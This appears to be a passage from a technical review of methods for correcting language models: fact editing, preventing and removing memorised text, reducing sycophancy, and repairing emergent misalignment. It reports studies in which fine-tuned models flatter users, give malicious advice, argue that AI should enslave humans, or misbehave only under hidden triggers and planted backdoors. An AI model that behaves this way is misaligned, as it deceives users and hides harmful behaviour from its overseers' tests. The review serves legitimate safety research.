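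A realistic test also has to include more than one edit. Yang, Sun and colleagues made 1,000 corrections in a row to each of three models. Afterwards, ROME's edits worked on 0.1% of the questions for each model. Fine-tuning worked on 53.1%, 45.4% and 22.9%, but it badly damaged the models' other knowledge. On a test of whether answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, the fine-tuned models scored 7.2%, 20.4% and 0.4%.

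The researchers also tried making many edits at once. MEMIT did best when given all 1,000 together, but no method they tested this way reached 30% on Llama 3 8B.

### Thousands of facts

Much of the damage from fine-tuning came from the order of training. Editing studies had usually trained on one fact until the model learned it, then moved on to the next and never returned. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this depth-first training and compare it with the normal, breadth-first procedure, which goes through all the facts several times.

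With 1,000 ZsRE facts and Llama 3 8B, changing only the training order from depth-first to breadth-first raised one fine-tuning method's success rate from 75.3% to 99.7% and another's from 3.8% to 90.5%. To see why depth-first training did worse, the researchers split the facts into five groups. After depth-first training on each group in turn, the model got 96% of the last group right but only 51% of the first, because later facts had overwritten earlier ones. With breadth-first training, it got at least 97% of every group right.

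Updating the weights on several facts at a time, instead of one, then reduced the damage to general ability. Larger batches made fine-tuning worse in *Mirage*, but that study still finished training on each batch before starting the next, which is the flaw that breadth-first training removes.

Yang, Tang and colleagues also tested 160 locations in Llama 3 8B to find the best part of the model to train. Nearly all of them could store the new facts almost perfectly, which fits Hase and colleagues' explanation. The location mattered more for side effects. Training a single feed-forward matrix in a later layer did the least harm to general ability, while training in early layers worked better for reworded questions. Training the whole model, or several layers, worked poorly.

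Their final method, LocFT-BF, combines breadth-first training, small batches and a well-chosen location. The table compares it with specialised editing methods after 3,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B. The models generated their answers without teacher forcing. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks.

| Method | Original question | Reworded question | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
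| No edits | | | 57.3% |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7% |
| UltraEdit | 34.9% | 22.7% | 55.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7% |
| RLEdit | 66.7% | 59.4% | 57.4% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0% |

LocFT-BF had the highest success rate on the original questions in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. The specialised editors also gave inconsistent results. AlphaEdit, which is designed to avoid changing knowledge the model should keep, succeeded on 64.5% of these facts in Llama 3 but only 3.3% in Mistral 7B.

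The method also scaled to 100,000 edits on Qwen2.5-72B. The edited model gave the new answer to 99.8% of the original questions, and its general ability score fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) had already reported that fine-tuning with two small changes could match or beat specialised editing methods when there were many facts to change.

LocFT-BF is supervised fine-tuning that updates only a small part of the model, although its developers call it model editing. The evidence therefore favours training for correcting many facts, provided that the training changes only the right part of the model.

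Breadth-first training needs all the facts together. When a new correction arrives, a developer can add it to the earlier ones and train again. At the reported 0.27 seconds per fact, retraining on 3,000 facts takes about 14 minutes. For a single urgent correction, ROME is a reasonable alternative. On individual QAEdit questions, Llama 3 8B answered 69.1% correctly after ROME and 56.0% after fine-tuning, though the two methods were close on the other models.

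None of these methods reliably removes the wrong fact. In the table, about a quarter of reworded questions still don't get the new answer, rising to 42% for the 72-billion-parameter model with 100,000 edits. The scores don't show how often the old answer comes back. More varied training questions help, because LocFT-BF normally has only one per fact. CounterFact's reworded prompts start with unrelated text, and adding such text to the training data was enough for LocFT-BF to overtake MEMIT and AlphaEdit on that benchmark.

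Developers could also leave the model unchanged and put the correct fact in the prompt. Yang, Sun and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison and acknowledged that these methods might answer questions better.

### Preventing memorisation during training

A model memorises text when it learns it too well. It can then reproduce long passages word for word, which may expose private information or infringe copyright.

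The simplest remedy is deduplication. It reduces memorisation, but near-copies are hard to catch because the same news story may appear on many websites with different headlines, advertisements and footers. Some memorisation also remains after deduplication. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro studied two Pythia models trained on deduplicated text and could still sample 20,000 memorised passages for each.

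The goldfish loss, which Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, keeps the text but excludes some of its tokens from the loss:

Loss = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Gᵢ is 0 if token i is excluded from the loss and 1 otherwise, and |G| is the number of tokens included. The goldfish loss excludes about one token in k, often with k = 3 or 4, regardless of whether copying could predict that token. HAPAX uses the same kind of mask but excludes tokens that continue a repeated pair.

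The model is never trained to predict the excluded tokens, so it is less likely to get them right when reproducing a passage. If it predicts each trained token correctly with probability 0.999 and each excluded token with probability 0.95, then with k = 3 the chance of reproducing 256 tokens exactly is about 1%. The chance would be 77% if the model had been trained to predict every token.

The method must exclude the same tokens every time a passage appears. If the choice were random, the model would eventually be trained on every token in a passage that appeared often enough. Hans and colleagues therefore compute a hash, a fixed but random-looking number, from each run of 13 tokens and exclude the next token if the hash falls below a threshold. The method then excludes nearly the same tokens from a news story on every website, even if the headlines differ, so it also handles many of the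 near-copies that deduplication misses.

In an extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 100 Wikipedia articles, 100 times each. The model memorised 84 of them word for word with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss at k = 4. In a more realistic test, they mixed 2,000 Wikipedia passages, each repeated 50 times, into 20 billion tokens of training text for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. With k = 3 or 4, its continuations of these passages were mostly no closer to the originals than those of a model that had never seen them.

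The results hold up in larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* measured the overlap between a model's continuation and the original from 0 to 1. After 128 exposures, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while goldfish models stayed below 0.4, even though their training excluded only 2% of tokens. *Democratizing AI* (2025) used k = 2 in continued training of models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. Exact recitation fell to about the level of text the models had not trained on. It was slightly higher in the larger model, probably because that model had already memorised some of the excluded tokens during its original pretraining, and the goldfish loss can't make a model forget.

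The downside is modest, and much smaller than with HAPAX. With k = 4, a model needs about a third more text to be trained to predict the same number of tokens. When Hans and colleagues matched that number, the models predicted new text about equally well, and benchmark scores did not consistently fall.

The goldfish loss prevents the model from learning parts of a passage, but the model still learns the rest. In the extreme test, it reproduced fragments about twice as long as those from a model that had never seen the articles. An attacker can also often tell whether a passage was in the training data. One test identified more than 60% of the training passages while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of others. A wide beam search also recovered more text when k was large, though k = 3 resisted it.

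### Removing memorised text from a finished model

Retraining a model from scratch to remove memorised text is rarely practical. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, compared 17 methods: three that change the original training, three kinds of fine-tuning, and 11 that find and remove neurons or weights. They used small four-layer models and planted two kinds of unwanted text in the training data. "Noise" was ordinary text with some tokens altered, and a "backdoor" was a trigger followed by one token repeated to the end.

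The table shows some of the results for models trained on Wikipedia text. Lower is better throughout.

| Method | Noise recited | Perplexity | Time | Backdoor recited | Perplexity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 56.9 | | 100% | 63.2 | |
| Fine-tuning on corrected passages | 0% | 74.8 | 5 s | 0% | 79.9 | 6 s |
| Fine-tuning on corrected passages and other text | 0% | 51.8 | 3,650 s | 0% | 57.9 | 3,761 s |
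| Removing neurons by Integrated Gradients | 0% | 64.5 | 1,004 s | 100% | 63.1 | 2,385 s |
| Removing weights by BalancedSubnet | 0% | 57.2 | 93 s | 0% | 71.9 | 918 s |

None of the three changes to the original training both prevented memorisation and left a usable language model. (The goldfish loss was not among them.)

BalancedSubnet, the researchers' own method, learns which weights to remove. It searches for weights that the memorised passages depend on and penalises choosing any that ordinary text also depends on. A search for copying neurons could use the same kind of penalty.

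Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that removing weights is the best approach because fine-tuning takes too long. But fine-tuning on the broader data removed the planted text just as completely and left the models better at predicting ordinary text, although some of that improvement may come from more training. Each run went through its data five times, and the researchers didn't look for the smallest amount that would have been enough.

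The weight-removal methods were then tested on two Pythia models, using passages the models were known to have memorised. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, BalancedSubnet reduced recitation from 53.5% to 9.1% in 89 seconds and raised perplexity by 5%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it reduced recitation from 89.3% to 6.5% in 233 seconds and raised perplexity by 17%. Fine-tuning was not tested on these models, so there is still no comparison of the two approaches at a realistic size. The evidence is better for removing weights when a known passage must be removed the same day, but fine-tuning is worth trying first if quality matters more than time.

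### Pruning attention heads

BalancedSubnet needs a list of the passages to remove. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro tried to reduce memorisation without one, by pruning attention heads that a model doesn't need for ordinary text. They gave each head a switch, started with all the switches on, and trained only the switches. The training objective penalised every active head and any increase in the loss on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

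The table shows the effect on perplexity and on the number of passages where the model, given 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. Each random result is the average over five random draws of the same number of heads.

| Model | Heads kept | Perplexity: original, pruned, random | Passages recited: original, pruned, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 471 of 1,200 | 10.08, 9.16, 146.82 | 5,540, 473, 330 |
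| Pythia 2.8B | 628 of 1,024 | 7.56, 7.32, 18.30 | 20,000, 2,875, 4,326 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 650 of 1,024 | 6.90, 6.73, 17.20 | 20,000, 3,500, 4,751 |

Removing heads at random suppressed recitation about as well as removing the chosen heads in GPT-2 XL, and nearly as well in the other two models, but it ruined the models' predictions. So the choice of heads mattered mainly for preserving language ability. Almost any large disturbance seems to break recitation, which isn't surprising, because a passage no longer counts as recited if a single token differs. A pruned model might still reproduce most of a private letter with a few words changed.

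The improvement in perplexity is less impressive than it looks because the researchers chose which heads to remove using WikiText and measured perplexity on another part of WikiText. When they chose heads using LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the method removed fewer heads and suppressed less recitation. LAMBADA accuracy stayed within about half a point of the original in all three models. The researchers don't report how models pruned using one benchmark performed on the other, and they didn't test factual recall or work with long prompts. Removing up to 61% of a model's heads could easily have damaged its ability to quote a document in its prompt.

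The random results for GPT-2 XL also seem to contain an error. The recitation counts are identical whether 471 or 642 heads remain, which is very unlikely for separate random draws. The perplexities differ, so the main conclusion about language ability probably stands.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro describe their method as a way to suppress recitation, not to make a model forget, and their measurements support this. In the original Pythia 2.8B, the most likely token's raw score was 8.79 points higher than the runner-up's on memorised passages and 2.01 points higher on others. After pruning, the gaps were 3.60 and 1.86. The gap was still unusually large on memorised passages, and different prompts or a search over several continuations might recover more of the memorised text.

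## Flattery and harmful traits learned in training

Flattery and malice can affect almost any answer, so developers have no single wrong fact or memorised passage to change and usually try to correct these traits with more training data. This works well on ordinary tests, sometimes with very few examples. But training all of a model's weights can damage its other abilities, and some models that seem fixed still misbehave when a prompt resembles the data that caused the problem.

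### Flattery as a relative of copying

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user against the evidence. As in a copying error, the model repeats an answer from the prompt instead of giving the right one. But the answer comes from the user's stated opinion, so sycophancy can occur without worked examples. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) relate it to the biases that Zhao and colleagues found in few-shot prompts.

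Sycophancy is also hard to count, for much the same reasons. On a question with two options, a model that ignores the user's opinion will still agree with it about half the time. On a political question there may be no right answer, so agreement isn't clearly an error. Wei and colleagues therefore also tested models on 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest of Google's Flan-PaLM models rejected nearly all of these sums when the user gave no opinion, but the models tended to agree when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who believed the sum.

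Instruction tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate of agreement with users on opinion questions by 26%. Larger models also agreed more, perhaps because they are better at working out which option fits the user's views.

### Teaching a model that an opinion is not evidence

To reduce flattery, Wei and colleagues made artificial prompts from labelled examples in 17 public datasets. They turned the examples into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and added an invented user who agreed or disagreed regardless of whether the claim was true. A model could not do well on this data by always siding with the user or always contradicting them, and training against copying needs the same precaution.

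They also removed every claim that the model misjudged when no user gave an opinion. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, the desired answers look random to it, and it may learn to guess. The 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically without this filter and was almost perfect on the false sums with it. The 8-billion-parameter model learned to accept every false sum, however strictly they filtered the data.

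The 100% score on sums may overstate the improvement, because every sum in the test was false and a model that had simply learned to reject sums would have scored the same. On opinion questions, agreement with the user fell by only 4.7% to 10.0%. The study tested only a fix to the training data, and the models it used are now old.

### Training only some of the attention heads

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, studied a different kind of flattery. When a user responded to its answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Llama 2 13B Chat apologised almost every time and abandoned 81% of its right answers.

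To find the attention heads involved, they ran the model on this challenge and on a version in which the user agrees with the answer. They replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second, and measured the change in

F = y(apology) / (y(apology) + y(standing firm))

where y is the model's score for the first word of each reply. About 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect. Replacing the outputs of the most important heads with averages cut the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%. Accuracy after the challenge rose much less, from 30% to 40% or 44% (the paper gives both figures). A model can stop apologising and still give the wrong answer.

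Chen and colleagues then used training to improve on this, with examples of a model defending its right answers and revising its wrong ones. They trained one version of each model in full and, in another, only the 32 to 192 highest-ranked heads. Each cell in the table gives the scores for the original model, the version trained in full, and the version with only the chosen heads trained, in that order.

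| Model | Right answers kept when challenged | School maths (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2%, 80.0%, 80.3% | 24.7%, 14.6%, 23.5% | 16.5%, 2.4%, 17.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 18.9%, 84.1%, 86.7% | 33.9%, 25.3%, 35.5% | 23.2%, 18.3%, 20.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 23.7%, 86.1%, 91.3% | 49.5%, 45.3%, 51.2% | 37.8%, 8.9%, 36.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.6%, 78.5%, 84.7% | 42.6%, 32.5%, 43.8% | 29.3%, 20.1%, 36.0% |

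With the same data, training only the chosen heads reduced flattery at least as much as the other method and did far less damage.

The choice of heads explains only part of this. When the researchers trained 64 random heads in the 13-billion-parameter model, it kept 74.1% of its right answers on average, so random heads gave about four-fifths of the improvement that the chosen heads did. With low-rank adapters spread over the network, the model kept 79.7% and scored 37.9% in maths, higher than with the chosen heads. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from limiting how far training can change the model, and less from knowing where the flattery arises.

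Neither training method generalised well. On the kind of opinion questions that Wei and colleagues used, Llama 2 13B matched the user's view 83.5% of the time before training, 80.7% after full training and 81.3% after training only the chosen heads. A model can learn to stand by its answer when asked "Are you sure?" and still agree with users' political views to please them.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found training methods and data that reduced ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, and that the best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers. Anthropic didn't test whether the gains would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

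### The GPT-4o episode

Preference data can also cause flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

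The release checks included no test for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on a Friday. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The immediate remedy was therefore a new prompt and a rollback, rather than new training data or an edit to the weights. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised longer-term changes to both training and system prompts.

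OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. But the explanation is plausible, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. Sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 also rose after preference training.

### Harmful traits from narrow training data

Fine-tuning can produce much worse traits, even when the training data seems unrelated to them. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then responded to unrelated questions by giving malicious advice and arguing that AI should enslave humans.

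Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect with wrong advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. To find out why, these OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after harmful training, and tested them by steering. If h is the model's internal state at a token and d is the feature's direction, steering replaces h with

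h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α suppresses it. The most influential feature is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it reduced malice in the models trained on bad data.

This suggests how narrow training can have a broad effect. In pretraining, the model learned to imitate many kinds of character. It is more likely to write insecure code when it acts like a villain, so training on insecure code makes it more likely to act like one, which includes giving bad advice on everything else. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) supports this account. A model can learn the narrow fault alone if training includes an extra penalty, but the broad version fits the data better and is more robust to disturbance.

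Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Steering a single feature brought the misaligned models back to nearly their original rates of harmful answers.

### How little data repairs the damage

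Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a model with ordinary fine-tuning. They took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code in batches of four examples. After 35 batches, only 0.1% of its answers on the misalignment test were harmful. The paper gives the total as 120 examples, although 35 batches of four would be 140. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, with 0.5% of answers still harmful.

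The model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Unrelated good examples can apparently suppress the villainous persona without correcting the original fault.

Both steering and retraining worked, but Wang and colleagues didn't compare them at the same level of side effects. In the steering tests, they allowed up to 10% of answers to be incoherent. Retraining changes the weights once, while steering has to be applied every time the model runs unless a developer builds the added vector into the model.

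The features may be more useful for detecting bad data than for repairing a model. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. This increase in activity can be detected only after a model has trained on the dataset, and it doesn't identify the examples responsible.

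### Steering during training

Persona vectors offer a simpler way to find a direction for a trait. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a description of the trait and collects the model's activations when it does and doesn't show that trait:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

A developer can subtract v while the model is running. In preventative steering, the developer instead adds v during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The added vector already supplies the trait, so fine-tuning is less likely to change the weights to produce it.

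In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested preventative steering on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on data full of either flattery or false statements, the models showed the trait at rates of 89% to 100%. The strongest preventative steering lowered these rates to between 28% and 76% for flattery, and to between 70% and 95% for false statements.

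Subtracting the vector at run time brought both traits below 6%, but Tang and colleagues did this only to the original models, which started at 4% to 34%. The two methods were tested on different tasks, so the figures don't show which is better.

Preventative steering also changed behaviour it wasn't meant to affect. The table shows the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench test that the models fulfilled after training on false statements.

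| Model | No steering | Strongest preventative steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

This side effect was welcome, but it may not always be. With the flattery data, the rate for Llama 3.1 rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single run, so small changes may be noise. General knowledge scores moved by at most 2.1 points as steering increased, so a standard capability test would have missed the large changes. Anyone who prunes neurons to stop copying should also check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

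### Repairs that only hide the problem

A repaired model can pass its tests and still have the harmful trait. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. The model gave harmful answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but this rose to 22.3% when the system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. That format resembled the insecure code closely enough to bring back the harmful behaviour.

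The same thing happened with recipes. The researchers put poisonous ingredients in fish recipes, which made up 20% of the data, and left the other recipes harmless. The trained model gave no harmful answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Adding the good data afterwards worked much better. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 0.41% of the time with the Python format, compared with zero for an untouched model. The remaining harmful answers are a reason for caution about the repair with 120 or 140 examples, since Wang and colleagues tested that repair on questions without such a cue.

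Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent the trait from spreading. During training, the system prompt asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request. The developer then leaves the request out. Dubiński and colleagues found that this often removed harmful answers on ordinary tests, but that the training prompt, and sometimes harmless prompts with similar wording, could bring them back. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then asked it other questions under the training prompt. 21.6% of its answers were harmful when another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself.

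Training against copying could fail in a similar way. A model might stop copying on prompts that resemble ordinary tests but continue on prompts with an unusual format, so the held-out tests need to vary the format as well as the task.

### When clean data makes bad data worse

Developers often screen training data one example at a time. This may not be enough, because the same examples can be harmless in one dataset and harmful in another, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning*.

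In their main experiment, they told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German on 72.0% of the test questions that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

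More training doesn't explain this. Training for the same number of steps on the original 5,000 lists produced no German answers, and training on 20 times as many lists for Michael produced at most 4.0% German answers.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model. In a simplified form, suppose the strength of the trait is

trait = a × task + b × name

where "task" is 1 for number lists and 0 otherwise, and "name" is 1 if the prompt mentions Michael. In the first dataset both are always 1, so the data only require a + b = 1. Training might settle on a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, to take invented numbers. An ordinary question from Michael isn't about number lists, so the trait has a strength of only 0.1. The added lists have the task without the name and show no trait, which forces a down to 0 and b up to 1. Michael's name now triggers the trait on any question.

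The same effect appeared with a harmful trait, though it was weaker. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of a model cheating on its tasks, paired with an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, the trained model gave harmful answers to 6.7% of questions, about as many as before training. When they replaced 80% of the examples with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7%. A filter that missed a few bad examples could therefore leave a dataset more dangerous than a test of those examples alone would suggest. Testing the finished model with cues from its training data is a better safeguard, but it requires knowing which cues to try.

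### Filtering the data before pretraining

Another option is to leave harmful material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared this with circuit breaking, a later step that trains small added weights to scramble the model's activations on dangerous topics. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about biology relevant to weapons.

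Filtering the training data and circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge about equally well on plain tests, but filtering lasted much longer. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, while ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and didn't noticeably reduce other abilities.

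Circuit breaking's one advantage over filtering was that it mostly stopped models from using a passage in the prompt that contained the dangerous answer, which filtered models could use. Combining the two methods gave the best protection, although no version withstood further training and such a passage together.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Models trained without toxic text haven't consistently been harder to misuse.

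Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested such a tendency in *Alignment Pretraining* by asking models of the same size to choose between a safe and a harmful action in invented situations involving AI systems. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any fine-tuning. The researchers had based their added documents on the first set of questions, but not the second.

| Pretraining data | Questions matched to the added documents | Other questions |
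|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model had only a slight preference for the safe action. Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped far more, even though they made up only about 1% of the training tokens. The advantage remained after the models received the same fine-tuning and preference training. When a system prompt asked for helpful and harmless behaviour, the model with good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

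Each of these models took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train, but Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the stories only in the last 10% of pretraining. They didn't compare this with steering the model or editing its weights. The average score on seven capability benchmarks fell by at most four points.

Copying errors are more like a tendency than a piece of knowledge, since almost all text contains some repetition. Adding examples of the right behaviour is therefore more promising than trying to filter out everything that teaches a model to copy. Adding examples worked for Yang and colleagues on their invented-word test.

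## What it costs to prune a very large model

Finding the neurons behind copied answers in a dense model with 405 billion parameters would take about 32 GPU-hours, which is very little for an organisation that can run such a model. Testing the edited model properly could take far more GPU time than finding the neurons, and fine-tuning it on a few thousand prompts could take less. These are estimates, because the largest model corrected by pruning in the studies above had 31 billion parameters.

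### Pruning to correct and pruning to shrink

Most pruning research aims to make models smaller and cheaper to run, so it removes the parts that contribute least. Ali, Katz and colleagues instead pruned with ten examples to improve a model on one task, removing the neurons with the most influence on the model's preferred answer.

A correction also removes too little to save much memory. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama 3 405B has 126 layers with 53,248 feed-forward neurons each, or 6.7 million in all. Each neuron has 49,152 weights, so the feed-forward blocks hold about 330 billion of the 405 billion parameters. In OPT-1.3B, the best edit against copying removed 7% of one feed-forward block. The same share of one block in Llama 3 405B would be 3,727 neurons, or 0.045% of the model's parameters. At two bytes per weight, deleting them would free less than 0.4 GB out of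 810 GB.

### Scoring 6.7 million neurons

Scoring is fast in small models. Ali, Katz and colleagues measured 3.74 to 4.68 seconds per example for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so their ten examples took less than a minute. The slowest of the four, Llama 3.1 8B, has 458,752 neurons. Running the model even once per neuron would have required 98,000 runs a second, so the code must have scaled many neurons at once.

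For the 405-billion-parameter model, suppose that a developer scores 300 vowel prompts of 25 tokens each, uses 20 steps for Integrated Gradients, and scales one whole layer at a time. Running a model forwards and backwards takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. Then

tokens: 300 × 25 × 20 × 126 = 18.9 million

operations: 18.9 million × 6 × 405 billion ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁹

time: 4.6 × 10¹⁹ / (4 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 115,000 seconds ≈ 32 GPU-hours

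Meta achieved the speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per H100 GPU when it trained this model on 16,384 of them. Short prompts may run more slowly. But scoring needs fewer than 6 operations per parameter, because that figure includes gradients for the weights, which the score doesn't use. The layers below the scaled one also give the same result at every step, so the code could compute them once. Together these savings could cut the computation to about a third.

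The measured 4.68 seconds per prompt allows a rough check. The large model has about 50 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B and about four times as many layers. If the time grows in proportion to both, 300 prompts take 78 GPU-hours. That is close enough to the earlier figure, given that the prompts and GPUs were probably different.

The formula that Ali and colleagues published for copying neurons scales one neuron at a time. Compared with scaling a whole layer at once, applying it literally would multiply the work by 53,248, to about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations or 1.7 million GPU-hours, which is 6% of the computation used to pretrain the model. Scaling the whole layer gives a slightly different score, though, because each neuron gets its share of the effect of switching off the entire layer, which may not equal the effect of switching off that neuron alone.

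The single-pass score that Lazaridis and colleagues used for repetition loops takes much less compute. It would take 46 seconds of GPU time on the same 300 prompts.

Memory is a harder limit than time. The weights take up 810 GB in 16-bit format and an H100 holds 80 GB, so the model needs at least 11 GPUs, which in practice means two servers with eight each. The 32 GPU-hours would take two hours on those 16 GPUs.

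### Searching and testing

The scores don't determine which layer to prune or how much of it to prune. Ali and colleagues tried ten pruning rates in every block, which would mean 1,260 versions of this model. Testing each version on 100 vowel prompts would still take little compute, about 1.8 GPU-hours in total, because the prompts are short and the model only has to output a number for each.

Loops and rambling show up only in long answers, which take much more GPU time to produce. A model can read a whole prompt at once, but it has to write its answer one token at a time, and the GPUs must fetch all the weights at every step. Suppose this cuts the useful speed to a tenth of the training speed. Lazaridis and colleagues tested each edit on 128 outputs of up to 1,536 tokens, nearly 200,000 tokens in all. Running the same test on the large model would take 1.1 GPU-hours per version.

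The table applies the same assumptions to several kinds of test. The maths test has about 1,300 problems, and the estimate allows 1,000 tokens for each answer.

| Step | Amount of work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring, one layer scaled at a time | 300 prompts | 32 |
| Search with short answers | 1,260 versions, 100 prompts each | 1.8 |
| Search with long answers | 1,260 versions, 128 outputs each | 1,400 |
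| Search with long answers, candidates only | 35 versions, 128 outputs each | 39 |
| Held-out prompts | Original, final edit and five random edits, 96 outputs each | 6 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | Original and final edit, with and without reasoning | 29 |
| Retrieval | 100 prompts of 128,000 tokens | At least 7 |

An exhaustive search with long answers would cost over 40 times as much as the scoring, and still more than four times as much if generation ran at the full training speed. In practice, nobody would search exhaustively. Lazaridis and colleagues compared 35 versions in their search on Qwen3.5-4B, and comparing 35 here would cost only slightly more than the scoring. But one maths benchmark adds almost as much again, and they ran five benchmarks in both modes.

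Skipping the long tests would be risky. When Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues pruned a small model in an experiment described below, their test measured only which of seven emotion words the model gave the highest probability. Two of the three pruned versions passed this test on held-out data. But when these two versions generated their own answers, one named one of the seven emotions in 29% of cases and the other in 2%, down from 39% before pruning.

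People also have to check the automatic tests. Lazaridis and colleagues had reviewers read 81 outputs without knowing the loop detector's results. The first two judgments matched on 69 outputs, and a third settled the rest. Compared with these judgments, the detector missed 8 of 44 repetitive outputs and wrongly flagged 5 of the 37 others. This checking takes a person hours whether the model has 4 billion or 405 billion parameters.

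### Removing whole experts

The evidence for pruning models above 100 billion parameters comes from research on compression, and the largest of these models are mixtures of experts. Removing experts from such a model saves memory but leaves the computation per token about the same.

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, tested expert pruning on models with 20 billion to a trillion parameters. In each layer, a component called the router decides which experts process a token x and how much weight g each one gets. If f is an expert's output, REAP scores expert j by

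score = average of gⱼ(x) × ‖fⱼ(x)‖ over the tokens that the router sends to j

and removes the experts with the lowest scores. The average matters. Suppose one expert processes 1,000 tokens with a typical contribution of 0.2, and another processes 50 tokens with a contribution of 1.0. Adding up the contributions gives 200 and 50, so a method based on totals would remove the second expert. REAP would remove the first, because the second makes a large difference whenever the model uses it.

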